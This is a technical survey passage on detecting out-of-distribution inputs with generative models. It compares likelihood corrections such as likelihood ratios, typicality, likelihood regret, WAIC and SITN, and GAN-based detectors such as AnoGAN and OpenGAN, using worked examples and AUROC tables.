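$$p_{\text{new}}(f(x)) = p(x)\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|^{-1}$$

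so the density falls where $f$ spreads points out and rises where it pushes them together. For a standard Gaussian number, the density is 0.399 at 0 and 0.004 at 3. If one records each number's percentile instead, as a fraction between 0 and 1, the density is 1 everywhere. No information has been lost, but neither low density nor typicality can now distinguish any input from another.

Le Lan and Dinh proved that a suitable change of coordinates can impose almost any ranking of densities on the inputs. They also give an example with ordinary pixel values, in which about one pixel in 1,001 is white, with colour values confined to a cube of volume 1, and nearly all the others are black, with values spread over a cube of volume 1,000. The two groups have the same density, although white pixels are rare and stand out to the eye. (The paper gives the share of white pixels as $1001^{-3}$, but the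 densities match only for $1/1001$.) One pixel in 10,000 is a particular dark grey, also confined to a cube of volume 1. Its density is about ten times lower, so a perfect density model flags the grey pixels and accepts the white ones.

Zhang and colleagues reply that a change of coordinates cannot give positive density to an input that had none, so if house numbers have zero density in the distribution of photographs, they remain detectable in any coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh answer that even slight Gaussian noise in the images makes every density positive. Both points are mathematically sound, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption of no overlap cannot be tested.

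The argument about coordinates explains less of the experimental results than the other arguments do. It shows that likelihood is not guaranteed to rank inputs correctly, but it gives no reason to expect that a model trained on photographs will score house numbers higher, or that the ranking will be correct when the model is trained on house numbers instead.

### Low-dimensional regions

Kamkari and colleagues explain both the high density and its dependence on direction. Images occupy regions with far fewer dimensions than they have pixel values, and simpler images occupy regions with even fewer. A model can assign a very high density to such a thin region while giving it almost no probability.

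Their example is a mixture of two Gaussians in three dimensions. The familiar component has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in two directions and a tiny $\varepsilon$ in the third, so it resembles a sheet. The unfamiliar component has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in only one direction and $\varepsilon$ in the other two, so it resembles a thread, and it has a small weight $\delta$. The ratio of the densities at their centres is

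$$\frac{p(\text{thread})}{p(\text{sheet})} = \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\cdot\frac{\sigma}{\varepsilon}$$

With $\sigma = 1$, $\delta = 10^{-6}$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$, one sample in a million comes from the thread, but the density there is 100 times higher. If the unfamiliar data instead filled more dimensions than the familiar data, a high density would mean a large probability, and the model would generate such inputs. This fits the good results for models trained on SVHN or MNIST. It also fits Kim and Yoon's experiment, because noise in every pixel thickens the thread in all directions.

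To test the idea, Kamkari and colleagues used the model itself to estimate the dimension of the region around each image. For a flow, they counted the latent directions in which a small step noticeably changes the image. In a flow trained on clothing, handwritten digits had higher likelihoods but lower dimensions than the clothing. Treating low dimension as a second warning sign raised a flow's AUROC for detecting house numbers among CIFAR-10 photographs from 0.063 to 0.936. For CelebA faces, it rose only from 0.391 to 0.655, so low dimension explains that case only partly. The estimates are also uncertain, since the method for diffusion models gives very different dimensions from established estimators, and detection uses only their ranking.

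## Corrections to the likelihood score

Combining the likelihood with an estimate of dimension is one of many corrections that keep the generative model and change only the score computed from it. Most add a second quantity to account for whatever gives simple images high likelihoods. Some of the corrected scores are high for unfamiliar inputs and others are low, so each formula below is given with its direction.

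### Subtracting what any image model would know

If smooth backgrounds and similar neighbouring pixels raise the likelihood of every image, a second model that has learned only such general features can measure how much they contribute. Ren and colleagues proposed this in 2019. Their score, as Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato (2019) describe it in *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, is the log likelihood ratio

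$$\log p_\theta(x) - \log p_{\theta_0}(x)$$

where $\theta$ are the weights of the ordinary model and $\theta_0$ those of the background model. A low value suggests an unfamiliar input. The background model trains on damaged copies of the familiar images, in which random values replace about 10% to 20% of the pixels. This destroys much of what the images show but keeps their general statistics. Suppose a photograph has a log likelihood of −7,400 under the ordinary model and −7,900 under the background model, while a house number has −5,100 and −5,200. The house number has the higher likelihood, but the photograph has the higher ratio, 500 against 100.

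The correction requires training a second model and computing two likelihoods per input. Its success varies greatly with the type of model. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and SVHN as the unfamiliar one, Kim and Yoon measured an AUROC of 0.851 using a flow, but Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020), in *Likelihood Regret*, measured only 0.265 using a VAE. Xiao et al. suggest that the VAE's narrow latent code smooths out the background, which leaves little contrast between the two models. The correction can also fail with a flow. When Kim and Yoon used MNIST as the familiar set and Fashion-MNIST as the unfamiliar one, it reduced the AUROC from 0.979 to 0.087, reversing an almost perfect ranking.

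Serrà and colleagues (2020) replaced the background model with an ordinary image compressor. Their score, which is high for unfamiliar inputs, is

$$S(x) = -\log_2 p(x) - L(x)$$

where $L(x)$ is the number of bits in the losslessly compressed file, for instance a PNG. A compressor that stores an image in $L$ bits implicitly gives it a probability of about $2^{-L}$, so this is also a likelihood ratio. It takes almost no extra computation, but it needs a compressor that suits the data, and many kinds of data have none.

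This correction can fail on pure noise. Xiao and colleagues' VAE, trained on CIFAR-10, needed 4.12 bits per dimension for photographs and 5.98 for images of random pixels. No lossless compressor can store such random pixels in fewer than 8 bits per value on average, so noise scores at most about $5.98 - 8 = -2.02$ per value. A photograph whose file takes fewer than 6.14 bits per value scores higher than that, and so looks less familiar than noise. Most of the photographs evidently compressed that well, because the AUROC for noise was 0.032, although the raw likelihood had detected noise perfectly. The VAE's likelihoods cover too narrow a range to outweigh the differences in file size. Glow needed 9.38 bits per dimension for noise, which would give a score of about +1.4 and avoid the problem. On house numbers, the correction worked well with the same VAE, giving an AUROC of 0.912.

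### Typicality and several statistics at once

Nalisnick and colleagues designed the typicality test mainly for batches of inputs. For a single input, the score is the distance from the average log likelihood of the $N$ training inputs:

$$S(x) = \Big|\log p(x) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i)\Big|$$

The average needs computing only once, so the test adds negligible computation per input. The test works if unfamiliar inputs have clearly higher or lower likelihoods than familiar ones, but fails if their likelihoods cluster around the familiar average. Suppose both groups have Gaussian log likelihoods with the same mean, but the standard deviation is 100 nats for familiar inputs and 50 for unfamiliar ones. The unfamiliar inputs then look more typical than the familiar ones, and the AUROC is 0.295. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) reports a milder case with CIFAR-10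 as the familiar set and CelebA as the unfamiliar one, where typicality had an AUROC of 0.421.

For flows, another version of the test measures how far the length of the latent code is from $\sqrt{d}$, the typical length of a Gaussian vector with $d$ coordinates. In Kim and Yoon's experiments, it scored 0.934 at detecting house numbers among CIFAR-10 photographs but 0.006 at detecting clothing among handwritten digits. The theoretical length is a poor reference point because trained flows do not match it exactly. For 32-by-32 colour images, $\sqrt{d}$ is 55.4, but *WAIC, but Why?* (Choi, Jang and Alemi, 2018) found that Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 mapped CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA images to average lengths between 42 and 54.

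Density of states estimation (DoSE), which Morningstar and colleagues published in 2021, applies the idea to several statistics $T_j$ at once:

$$S(x) = -\sum_j \log k_j(T_j(x))$$

Here $k_j$ is a smoothed histogram of the statistic over the training inputs. For a flow, the statistics are the log likelihood, the log density of the latent code and the stretching term. An image with an ordinary likelihood can stand out if its latent density is unusually high and its stretching term unusually low. DoSE needs little computation beyond the likelihood. But the log likelihood is the sum of the other two statistics, and adding the three $\log k_j$ terms treats the statistics as independent, so DoSE partly counts the same evidence twice.

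Typicality and DoSE also flag unusual members of the familiar dataset. CIFAR-10 is varied, and its photographs with plain backgrounds have extremely high likelihoods. When Bomatter and colleagues mixed CIFAR-10 photographs with images of house numbers, most of the 150 images that the two methods scored as least familiar were photographs. Adding file size did not solve the problem with faces. Kim and Yoon tested a mixture model fitted to latent density and PNG size, which reached only 0.405 with CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and CelebA as the unfamiliar one.

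### Refitting the latent code to one input

Likelihood regret, which Xiao and colleagues designed for VAEs, compares the model with itself. The encoder proposes a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for the latent code of an input. The method then searches for the values that suit this one input best, while the decoder stays fixed, and measures the improvement:

$$R(x) = \max_{\mu,\,s}\,\mathrm{ELBO}(x;\mu,s) \;-\; \mathrm{ELBO}\big(x;\mu_{\text{enc}}(x),s_{\text{enc}}(x)\big)$$

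A large regret suggests an unfamiliar input. Both terms concern the same image and the same decoder, so an image's simplicity largely cancels out.

Only the encoder's error remains. In the small VAE from the previous section, an encoder that gave the input (3, 1) a mean code of 0 instead of 0.9 reduced the ELBO by 4.05 nats. The search would recover those 4.05 nats, which would be the regret. With the ideal encoder, the regret is zero for every input, including the two unfamiliar ones. The method therefore works only to the extent that the encoder makes larger errors on unfamiliar inputs, and a better encoder could make it less useful.

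With ordinary encoders it worked well. Xiao and colleagues tested two versions, one that adjusts $\mu$ and $s$ directly and one that adjusts the encoder's weights for each input. The second was usually a little better:

| AUROC, VAE trained on CIFAR-10 | Likelihood | Background ratio | File size (PNG) | Likelihood regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.193 | 0.265 | 0.912 | 0.875 |
| CelebA | 0.465 | 0.447 | 0.641 | 0.714 |
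| LSUN (scenes) | 0.494 | 0.632 | 0.624 | 0.691 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.032 | 0.994 |
| Single-colour images | 0.258 | 0.470 | 1.000 | 0.974 |

Likelihood regret was the only method that never fell below chance. It performed worst on faces and scenes, whose textures resemble those in CIFAR-10. Computing it took less than 0.3 seconds per image on average, about as long as a careful likelihood estimate.

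Keeping the decoder fixed is essential. When Xiao and colleagues let the search adjust the decoder as well, the AUROC fell from 0.875 to 0.195 for house numbers and to 0.002 for noise. A whole decoder has enough free weights to fit almost any single image, so the improvement depends mostly on how easy the image is to fit. Overfitting during the original training also lowers the AUROC. The largest VAEs had slightly lower AUROCs on CIFAR-10, probably because their encoders had become less accurate on unseen photographs of the familiar kind, which increased the regret for those too.

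### Relying on the higher latent layers

A hierarchical VAE has several layers of latent codes. The lowest tends to describe details such as edges and textures, and higher layers describe broader features. An unfamiliar image can have a high likelihood because the low layers describe its details well, even if the top layers have nothing suitable for the object it shows. Havtorn and colleagues (2021) therefore compared two versions of the ELBO:

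$$S(x) = \mathrm{ELBO}(x) - \mathrm{ELBO}^{>k}(x)$$

One correction compares two ELBOs for the same input, both computed with a variational autoencoder that has several layers of codes. The first ELBO uses codes inferred from the image at every layer. The second uses inferred codes only above layer $k$, and the model generates the lower ones from them. A large difference means the model needs image-specific details to account for the input, which suggests that the input is unfamiliar. The method requires two ELBO calculations per input and a more complicated model. It fails if the top codes stop depending on the input, a common training problem called posterior collapse, because they then contain no information about what the image shows.

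Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *Optimizing Latent Dimension Allocation in Hierarchical VAEs*, studied how to size the layers. (Their text describes the second ELBO with the two groups of layers swapped, but their example reconstructions infer only the top code, as here.) They fix the total size $b$ of all $N$ codes and make each layer $r$ times as large as the one below it, so that layer $i$ has size

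$$l_i = b\,\frac{(1-r)\,r^{i-1}}{1-r^N}$$

For $b = 32$, $N = 3$ and $r = 0.5$, this gives layers of 18, 9 and 5 numbers after rounding. Of the four ratios tried (0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75), the best was 0.75 for Fashion-MNIST, 0.5 for MNIST and 0.25 for CIFAR-10, where the layers had 170, 43 and 11 numbers. These arrangements also did better than several in which the layers grew or stayed about the same size.

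Williamson and colleagues also prove that a best ratio exists, but the proof adds little. Layer sizes are whole numbers, so a fixed total allows only finitely many arrangements, and one of them must be at least as good as the rest. Finding the best ratio without unfamiliar data is harder. They chose the ratios using results on the test pairs themselves, so the reported improvement is probably somewhat optimistic. However, the same ratio was best for nearly every unfamiliar dataset paired with a given familiar one, so a ratio chosen on one kind of unfamiliar data may also work for others.

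### Uncertainty about the generative model itself

The corrections so far treat the trained generative model as given. But its likelihoods are predictions too, and they can be as unreliable on unfamiliar inputs as a classifier's answers. Choi and colleagues therefore trained an ensemble of five generative models with different random starting weights and computed the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion (WAIC):

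$$\mathrm{WAIC}(x) = \mathbb{E}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)] - \mathrm{Var}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)]$$

The mean and variance are computed across the models in the ensemble. The variance measures epistemic uncertainty about the likelihood, and a low score suggests an unfamiliar input.

The balance between the mean and the variance in WAIC depends on the units, because the variance is in squared units. Glow's log-likelihood was about 2,290 nats per image higher for house numbers than for CIFAR-10 photographs. If log-likelihoods across the ensemble have a standard deviation of 48 nats for house numbers and do not vary for photographs, the variance for house numbers is about 2,300, enough to cancel that advantage. In bits per dimension, the advantage is 1.075 and the variance only about 0.0005, so WAIC would rank the images almost exactly as the mean likelihood does.

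With five Glow models trained on CIFAR-10, WAIC raised the AUROC from 0.075 to 1.000 for detecting house numbers and from 0.756 to 0.997 for faces. This surprised Choi and colleagues, because their analysis implied that WAIC should fail. When they fitted an ensemble of Gaussians to samples from a Gaussian, WAIC was highest at the centre, where there are almost no samples, and fell steadily with distance, as the likelihood does. They suggest that WAIC worked on images because the likelihood of a house number depended heavily on each model's starting weights. WAIC was close to chance at detecting upside-down photographs (0.504), and on credit card fraud it hardly improved on a single model (0.947 against 0.946).

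Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato use disagreement between models differently. In their Bayesian VAE, the decoder has a probability distribution over its weights, given the training data, instead of one best setting. To draw samples from this distribution, they add noise and momentum to the training updates, so that the weights keep moving among plausible settings, and they save a copy after each pass through the data. A second version does the same for the encoder. For $M$ saved models, the score is

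$$D(x) = \frac{1}{\sum_m w_m^2}, \qquad w_m = \frac{p(x|\theta_m)}{\sum_{j} p(x|\theta_j)}$$

If all the models give $x$ the same likelihood, $D = M$. If one model's likelihood is far above the rest, $D$ is close to 1, which suggests an unfamiliar input. For two models, $D$ is 1.995 when their log likelihoods differ by 0.1 nats and 1.01 when they differ by 5 nats. Multiplying every model's likelihood by the same factor leaves $D$ unchanged, so an advantage that all the models give equally to simple images cancels, whereas in WAIC it remains in the mean. However, $D$ may fall to almost 1 too easily for large images, where log likelihoods can differ by tens of nats even on familiar inputs.

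They compared the two versions with several other scores, all using VAEs. In the last column, the unfamiliar images show two classes of clothing left out of the training data.

| AUROC (familiar / unfamiliar) | Fashion-MNIST / MNIST | SVHN / CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST / left-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.557 | 0.574 | 0.565 |
| Background ratio | 0.617 | 0.570 | 0.560 |
| Typicality | 0.482 | 0.395 | 0.482 |
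| WAIC | 0.541 | 0.293 | 0.446 |
| Bayesian VAE, decoder only | 0.904 | 0.807 | 0.693 |
| Bayesian VAE, decoder and encoder | 0.921 | 0.814 | 0.683 |

The Bayesian VAE scores much higher than the competing methods, but their scores are strangely low. Likelihood usually works very well when SVHN is the familiar set, with AUROCs above 0.98 for flows. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato acknowledge that their VAEs behaved differently, doing poorly on this pair and decently on the reverse. Xiao and colleagues got 0.924 for the background ratio on the first pair with their own VAE, about the same as the Bayesian VAE's score. The Bayesian method takes little more training than an ordinary VAE, but every saved model has to compute a likelihood for each new input.

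### The 2026 comparison on continuous flows

Bomatter and colleagues compared many of these corrections on continuous normalising flows, a newer type of model. A network assigns a velocity to every point, and following these velocities gradually turns random noise into an image. Following them backwards maps any image to a single noise vector. During training, the network receives a mixture of an image $x$ and a noise vector $z$ in random proportions and learns to predict $x - z$, the direction from the noise to the image.

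The same paper also introduced a score called Signal in the Noise (SITN), which tests whether the noise vector looks like random noise. For 32-by-32 colour images, the vector has 3,072 values, and for a familiar image these should behave like independent draws from a standard Gaussian. A test of length or latent density depends only on the sum of their squares. A vector in which every value is 1 would pass such a test because it has the expected length of 55.4, even though random noise would never look like that.

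SITN uses two statistics. The Anderson–Darling statistic $A$ sorts the values and measures how far their distribution departs from a standard Gaussian. The second statistic, $V$, concerns patterns. It splits the vector into frequencies and divides the standard deviation of their power by the mean. This ratio is about 1 for random noise and higher if a pattern, such as a checkerboard, concentrates the power in a few frequencies. The score is

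$$S(x) = \max\big(\hat F_A(A),\, \hat F_V(V)\big)$$

where $\hat F$ converts each statistic into the fraction of calibration images with an equal or lower value. An image that is extreme in either respect gets a high score.

| AUROC (familiar / unfamiliar) | Likelihood | WAIC | File size | Typicality | DoSE | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.105 | 0.332 | 0.782 | 0.790 | 0.802 | 0.946 |
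| CIFAR-10 / CelebA | 0.496 | 0.450 | 0.615 | 0.421 | 0.432 | 0.671 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.745 | 0.729 | 0.954 | 0.984 | 0.986 |
| SVHN / CelebA | 0.999 | 0.736 | 0.884 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.996 |
| CelebA / CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.609 | 0.224 | 0.688 | 0.717 | 0.910 |
| CelebA / SVHN | 0.179 | 0.449 | 0.077 | 0.656 | 0.776 | 0.986 |
| Average | 0.581 | 0.554 | 0.552 | 0.751 | 0.785 | 0.916 |

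Averaged over the six pairs, WAIC and the file-size correction did slightly worse than the uncorrected likelihood. Both improved results for house numbers among photographs, the best-known failure of the likelihood, but worsened them where the likelihood had been reliable, which a test on the house-number pair alone would not have shown.

With CelebA as the familiar set, the file-size correction's AUROC was 0.077, far below the 0.800 that Kim and Yoon got on the same pair. Both groups shrank the faces to 32 by 32 pixels and used PNG files, and their results for CIFAR-10 and SVHN nearly agree (0.794 and 0.782), so the flows trained on faces are a likely source of the difference. A correction can make a reversed ranking worse if file size explains the variation within each dataset but not the gap between them. Subtracting it then narrows the spread of scores within each dataset but leaves the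 datasets in the wrong order, so their scores overlap less. It is uncertain whether that happened here.

SITN was the best or nearly the best on every pair. It also had the highest average AUROC on CIFAR-10 photographs with 19 kinds of artificial damage, at 0.85, compared with 0.78 for DoSE, 0.69 for typicality and 0.59 for likelihood. It did worst on changed contrast (0.60) and fog (0.64). It gives false alarms on familiar photographs with large plain backgrounds, because the flow leaves visible traces of such areas in the noise.

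The theory does not guarantee that unfamiliar images will be detected. A perfect flow maps familiar images as a group to Gaussian noise, but it may also map a single unfamiliar image to a vector that passes both tests. Bomatter and colleagues prove a limit on false alarms, but it is loose for calibration sets of ordinary size. They held out 5,000 CIFAR-10 images for calibration, and with that many images and 95% confidence, the bound allows the false alarm rate to exceed its target by about 15 percentage points. The measured rate stayed close to the target.

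The statistics take almost no time to compute once the flow has mapped an image to noise. Training one flow took about 20 hours on the hardware used, and the likelihood calculations that SITN avoids took about 6 minutes per 1,000 images. WAIC was by far the slowest method, since training and running the four extra models took about 400 hours.

### Three very different results for WAIC

WAIC's AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN was 1.000 in the original paper by Choi and colleagues and 0.332 in the comparison by Bomatter and colleagues. The benchmark by Javid and colleagues lists it as 0.760.

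Javid and colleagues report a WAIC figure 0.428 higher than Bomatter and colleagues do, but lower figures for typicality (0.714 against 0.790) and DoSE (0.752 against 0.802). A generally easier test therefore does not explain the WAIC gap, and the cause should be something that specifically affects an ensemble's disagreement.

The results of Bomatter and colleagues do not fit one possible explanation, that the variance was computed in bits per dimension and was therefore too small to matter. If the variance had been negligible, WAIC would have scored about the same as the likelihood. Instead, it scored much higher with CIFAR-10 as the familiar set (0.332 against 0.105) and much lower with SVHN as the familiar set and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar one (0.745 against 0.980). The variance was large enough to change the ranking but contained little information about which images were unfamiliar.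 When they plotted it for photographs and house numbers, the two distributions overlapped heavily.

The type of model is a better explanation. Choi and colleagues used Glow, and the latent lengths varied more between their models for house numbers and faces than for CIFAR-10 photographs. Bomatter and colleagues suspect that their continuous flows give much more stable likelihoods from one training run to the next, which would remove the variation that WAIC needs. Javid and colleagues list WAIC separately from the diffusion-based methods, but their results table does not name the generative models behind the 0.760, so that figure cannot confirm the explanation. Running the same WAIC code on ensembles of both kinds of flow, with the same images and units, would test it directly. If the explanation is right, WAIC will become less useful as training becomes more consistent, because it relies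 on differences between models and would miss a mistake about house numbers that they all make.

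## Generative adversarial networks as detectors

The corrections in the previous section all start from a likelihood or a bound on it. A GAN provides neither, as *H-Alpha Anomalyzer* (2025) points out in a study of anomalies in solar images. A detection score therefore has to come from the discriminator or from how well the generator can reproduce the input.

### What the discriminator's output measures

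The discriminator learns to tell real training data from generated samples, but this does not ensure that it can detect inputs unlike both. The best discriminator for a given generator outputs $p_{\text{data}}/(p_{\text{data}}+p_G)$, which depends only on the ratio of the two densities. An input with a density of $10^{-40}$ under the data distribution and $10^{-42}$ under the generator gets an output of 0.99, or "almost certainly real", although such an input would almost never come from either distribution. Where both densities are zero, any output is equally good, and the proof in *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014) leaves the discriminator undefined there.

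Suppose the familiar data are Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the generator produces a Gaussian with the same mean but a slightly different spread. The ideal discriminator then gives these outputs:

| Generator's standard deviation | Output at 0 (familiar) | Output at 5 (unfamiliar) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.94 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.52 | 0.11 |

The discriminator ranks the two inputs correctly if the generator's spread is slightly too wide, and in reverse order if it is slightly too narrow. If the generator is perfect, the discriminator gives both inputs the same score. A trained discriminator may not follow the formula at 5 anyway, because fewer than one familiar example in a million lies that far out.

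Real training does not settle at the ideal solution either. The convergence proof assumes that training changes each network's function directly, but real training changes the network's weights, so *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) concludes that the proof does not apply. The two networks can also cycle, according to *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The discriminator's output for an unfamiliar input can then depend on when training stopped.

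### AnoGAN's search for a latent code

In 2017, Schlegl and colleagues published AnoGAN, which they used to look for signs of disease in optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show the layers of the retina in cross-section. *The Clinical Significance of Imaging Biomarkers Discoverable by Anomaly Detection Methods* (Wittmann, Seeböck and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first use of a GAN for anomaly detection.

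AnoGAN first trains a GAN on healthy scans only and then freezes it. For a new scan $x$, it picks a latent code $z$, generates the image $G(z)$ and measures how far this image is from $x$. Gradient descent then adjusts $z$ to reduce the mismatch, and the process repeats for a fixed number of steps. The mismatch that remains at the final code $z^*$ is the detection score:

$$A(x) = \alpha\,\lVert x - G(z^*)\rVert_1 + (1-\alpha)\,\lVert f(x) - f(G(z^*))\rVert_1$$

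The first term adds up the differences between pixels. The second compares $f$, the values in one of the discriminator's inner layers, so the method uses what the discriminator has learned about images without relying on its final output. *Efficient GAN-Based Anomaly Detection* (Zenati, Foo and colleagues, 2018) reimplemented AnoGAN with the original settings of 500 steps and $\alpha = 0.9$.

With the two clusters at $-3$ and $+3$, the empty midpoint at 0 can get a perfect score. Suppose $z$ is drawn from a standard Gaussian and the generator computes $G(z) = 3\tanh(5z)$, so that most codes produce values close to one of the clusters. The code $z=0$ still produces exactly 0. Every continuous generator that reaches both clusters has this problem, because it must also produce all the values in between.

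The search can also fail on a familiar input. Suppose the input is $+3$ and the search starts at $z=-1.5$, where the generator's output hardly changes with $z$. Gradient descent on the squared error with a step size of 0.01 then needs about 45,000 steps to reach the right cluster, and after 500 steps the distance would still be 6. Starting from several codes makes this failure less likely but multiplies the computation.

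Like a VAE's reconstruction error, the score ignores how unusual the final code is. Walluscheck, Gerken and colleagues (2024), in *Generative adversarial network–based reconstruction of healthy anatomy for anomaly detection*, avoid this by drawing codes evenly from a fixed range and keeping the search inside it. On X-ray CT scans of the brain, their search took 8,000 steps and about 110 seconds per image.

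### When the generator drops part of the data

Mode collapse makes some familiar inputs look unfamiliar. Suppose familiar inputs are split evenly between clusters at $-3$ and $+3$, but the generator produces only $+3$. If the score is the distance to the closest generated value, familiar inputs at $-3$ score 6, while an unfamiliar input at 0 scores 3. Half of the familiar inputs score higher than the unfamiliar one and half score lower, so the AUROC is 0.5.

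The ideal discriminator makes the opposite error. It outputs 1 at $-3$, because the generator never produces that value, and only 1/3 at $+3$, which accounts for all the generated data but only half the real data. It therefore rates the dropped cluster as more likely to be real than the one the generator has learned, although both are equally common in the real data.

A generator with mode collapse can still produce realistic samples. Walluscheck and colleagues mixed 25 generated brain scans with 25 real ones. Two radiologists misjudged about 20% of the scans, and two imaging scientists could not tell the generated scans from the real ones. This shows that the generated scans look real, but not which kinds of healthy brain the generator never produces. Reconstruction errors on a calibration set are more informative, since a missing group would appear as a cluster of familiar inputs with large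 errors.

A GAN may reproduce familiar images imperfectly even without obvious collapse. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the root mean square error in the same study was 0.076 for normal scans and 0.089 for scans with abnormalities. The gap is small partly because lesions cover only part of a scan. To reduce false alarms, Walluscheck and colleagues trained the GAN three times and flagged a region only if at least two of the three models did. This can remove false alarms that occur because one generator missed some normal detail, but not those that occur because all three missed it.

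### Replacing the search with an encoder

Zenati and colleagues removed the search by using a bidirectional GAN (BiGAN), which trains an encoder $E$ together with the generator. The discriminator receives pairs instead of single inputs. Each pair is either a real input with its encoded code, $(x, E(x))$, or a random code with its generated input, $(G(z), z)$:

$$\min_{G,E}\max_D\; \mathbb{E}_x[\log D(x,E(x))] + \mathbb{E}_z[\log(1-D(G(z),z))]$$

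The encoder has to invert the generator to make the two kinds of pair indistinguishable, so a new input needs only one pass through each network. On MNIST, the time per batch fell from 6,657 to 8 milliseconds.

Accuracy also improved, though by an uncertain amount. On KDD99, a set of network traffic records, AnoGAN had an F1 score of 0.785 when its anomaly score used the discriminator's output and 0.887 when it used the discriminator's inner features. The BiGAN reached 0.937 and 0.906 with the same two choices. AnoGAN's 0.887 cannot be right, because the paper gives it an average precision of 0.879 and an average recall of 0.830, and the average F1 cannot exceed the midpoint of the two, 0.854. The discriminator's output worked better than its features for the BiGAN on KDD99, but the features worked better on MNIST.

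In practice, a BiGAN's encoder and generator may not invert each other. *Combining GANs and AutoEncoders for Efficient Anomaly Detection* (2020) notes that BiGAN training does not directly require $G(E(x))$ to resemble $x$, so even a familiar input can be reconstructed poorly. It adds a consistency term to the training loss. *Adversarially Learned Anomaly Detection* (2018), the successor to Zenati and colleagues' method, similarly encourages consistency for both inputs and codes.

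Schlegl and colleagues chose a simpler order for f-AnoGAN, the fast version of their method. They trained the GAN first, froze it, and only then trained an encoder on healthy images. Pan, Sonneck and colleagues (2025), in *AutoQC-Bench*, give the encoder's loss as

$$\frac{1}{n}\lVert x - G(E(x))\rVert^2 + \frac{\kappa}{n_d}\lVert f(x) - f(G(E(x)))\rVert^2$$

where $n$ is the number of pixels, $n_d$ the number of discriminator features and $\kappa$ a weight. The same expression serves as the detection score. Wittmann and colleagues, whose team includes three of AnoGAN's creators, report that f-AnoGAN detected retinal fluid more accurately than AnoGAN on the same dataset. They caution that the test used small sections of scans instead of the full-width scans that clinics use.

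As in a VAE, the encoder's errors on unfamiliar images can help detection by raising those images' scores. But a poor code for a rare familiar image causes a false alarm that a longer search might have avoided.

### OpenGAN and the choice of when to stop

Kong and Ramanan (2021), in *OpenGAN*, returned to the discriminator's output and made it work much better with two changes. The GAN generates and judges a classifier's internal features instead of pixels, and a validation set with real unfamiliar examples determines which saved copy of the discriminator to keep. The full objective also allows training on real unfamiliar examples:

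$$\max_D\min_G\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{fam}}[\log D(x)] + \lambda_o\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{unf}}[\log(1-D(x))] + \lambda_G\,\mathbb{E}_z[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

With $\lambda_o = 0$, this is an ordinary GAN, which the paper calls OpenGAN-0. It still needs real unfamiliar examples to select the discriminator.

Features helped most on the harder datasets. When some classes of a dataset were treated as familiar and the rest as unfamiliar, using features instead of pixels raised OpenGAN-0's AUROC from 0.881 to 0.988 on SVHN and from 0.795 to 0.907 on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. These figures are probably optimistic, because the paper describes using the validation set both to select the discriminator and to measure the AUROC.

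The discriminator had to be selected from several saved copies because the last one was often not the best. Kong and Ramanan found no correlation between how well each copy separated real from generated data and how well it detected unfamiliar images. Generated data therefore could not replace real unfamiliar examples for choosing a copy, as one would expect if the discriminator's output depends on the generator's current mistakes.

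A stricter test used TinyImageNet as the familiar set, a second dataset for selection and a third for testing. OpenGAN-0 with features had an average AUROC of 0.980 over the 12 combinations. The pixel version was much more sensitive to the selection data. Its AUROC for detecting MNIST digits was 0.993 when the selection images came from SVHN but 0.550 when they came from CIFAR-10.

The results were weaker on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs in which a network labels every pixel. The unfamiliar pixels belonged to objects, such as strollers, outside the 19 known classes.

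| Method on Cityscapes | Real unfamiliar pixels in training | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | no | 0.721 |
| OpenGAN-0, features | no | 0.709 |
| Classifier of familiar against unfamiliar features | yes | 0.861 |
| Full OpenGAN, features | yes | 0.885 |

When trained without real unfamiliar pixels, the discriminator did slightly worse than the segmentation network's own confidence, even after selection. Most of the improvement came from the real examples, and the generated ones added 0.024.

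OpenGAN needs examples of unfamiliar inputs as well as familiar data. Its measured AUROC applies to a new kind of unfamiliar input only if those examples represent that kind well. For the version that trains on such examples, Kong and Ramanan acknowledge the risk that they may not. When the examples are available, a simple classifier on the same features is a strong alternative.

### GAN detectors in 2025 and 2026

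GANs are still used as detectors, often as baselines for newer methods. In *Learning Pathology-Sensitive Representations for Unsupervised Retinal OCT Anomaly Detection*, Haghighi, Gholami and colleagues (2026) tested f-AnoGAN on retinal OCT scans, the kind Schlegl and colleagues designed it for. Haghighi's team trained each model on 48,286 healthy scans and tested it on 2,019 scans, about half of which showed one of three diseases.

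| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| VAE | 0.685 |
| VQGAN (autoencoder trained with a discriminator) | 0.747 |
| f-AnoGAN | 0.763 |
| Adapted vision transformer | 0.921 |

f-AnoGAN beat the VAE, but its score is slightly below the 0.797 that Yan and colleagues got for the same three diseases with a plain denoising autoencoder and a different set of scans. *Anatomy-Aware Unsupervised Detection and Localization of Retinal Abnormalities in Optical Coherence Tomography* (2026) also lists 0.763 for f-AnoGAN, probably from the same experiment, so it is not independent confirmation.

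Haghighi and colleagues trained the vision transformer, a network pretrained on ordinary photographs, to separate healthy scans from copies with artificial defects, such as thinned layers or added fluid. Training on reconstruction without these copies gave an AUROC of only 0.625, and adding them raised it to 0.910. Some of the defects imitate real signs of retinal disease, so they gave the transformer useful information that f-AnoGAN lacked about what to detect.

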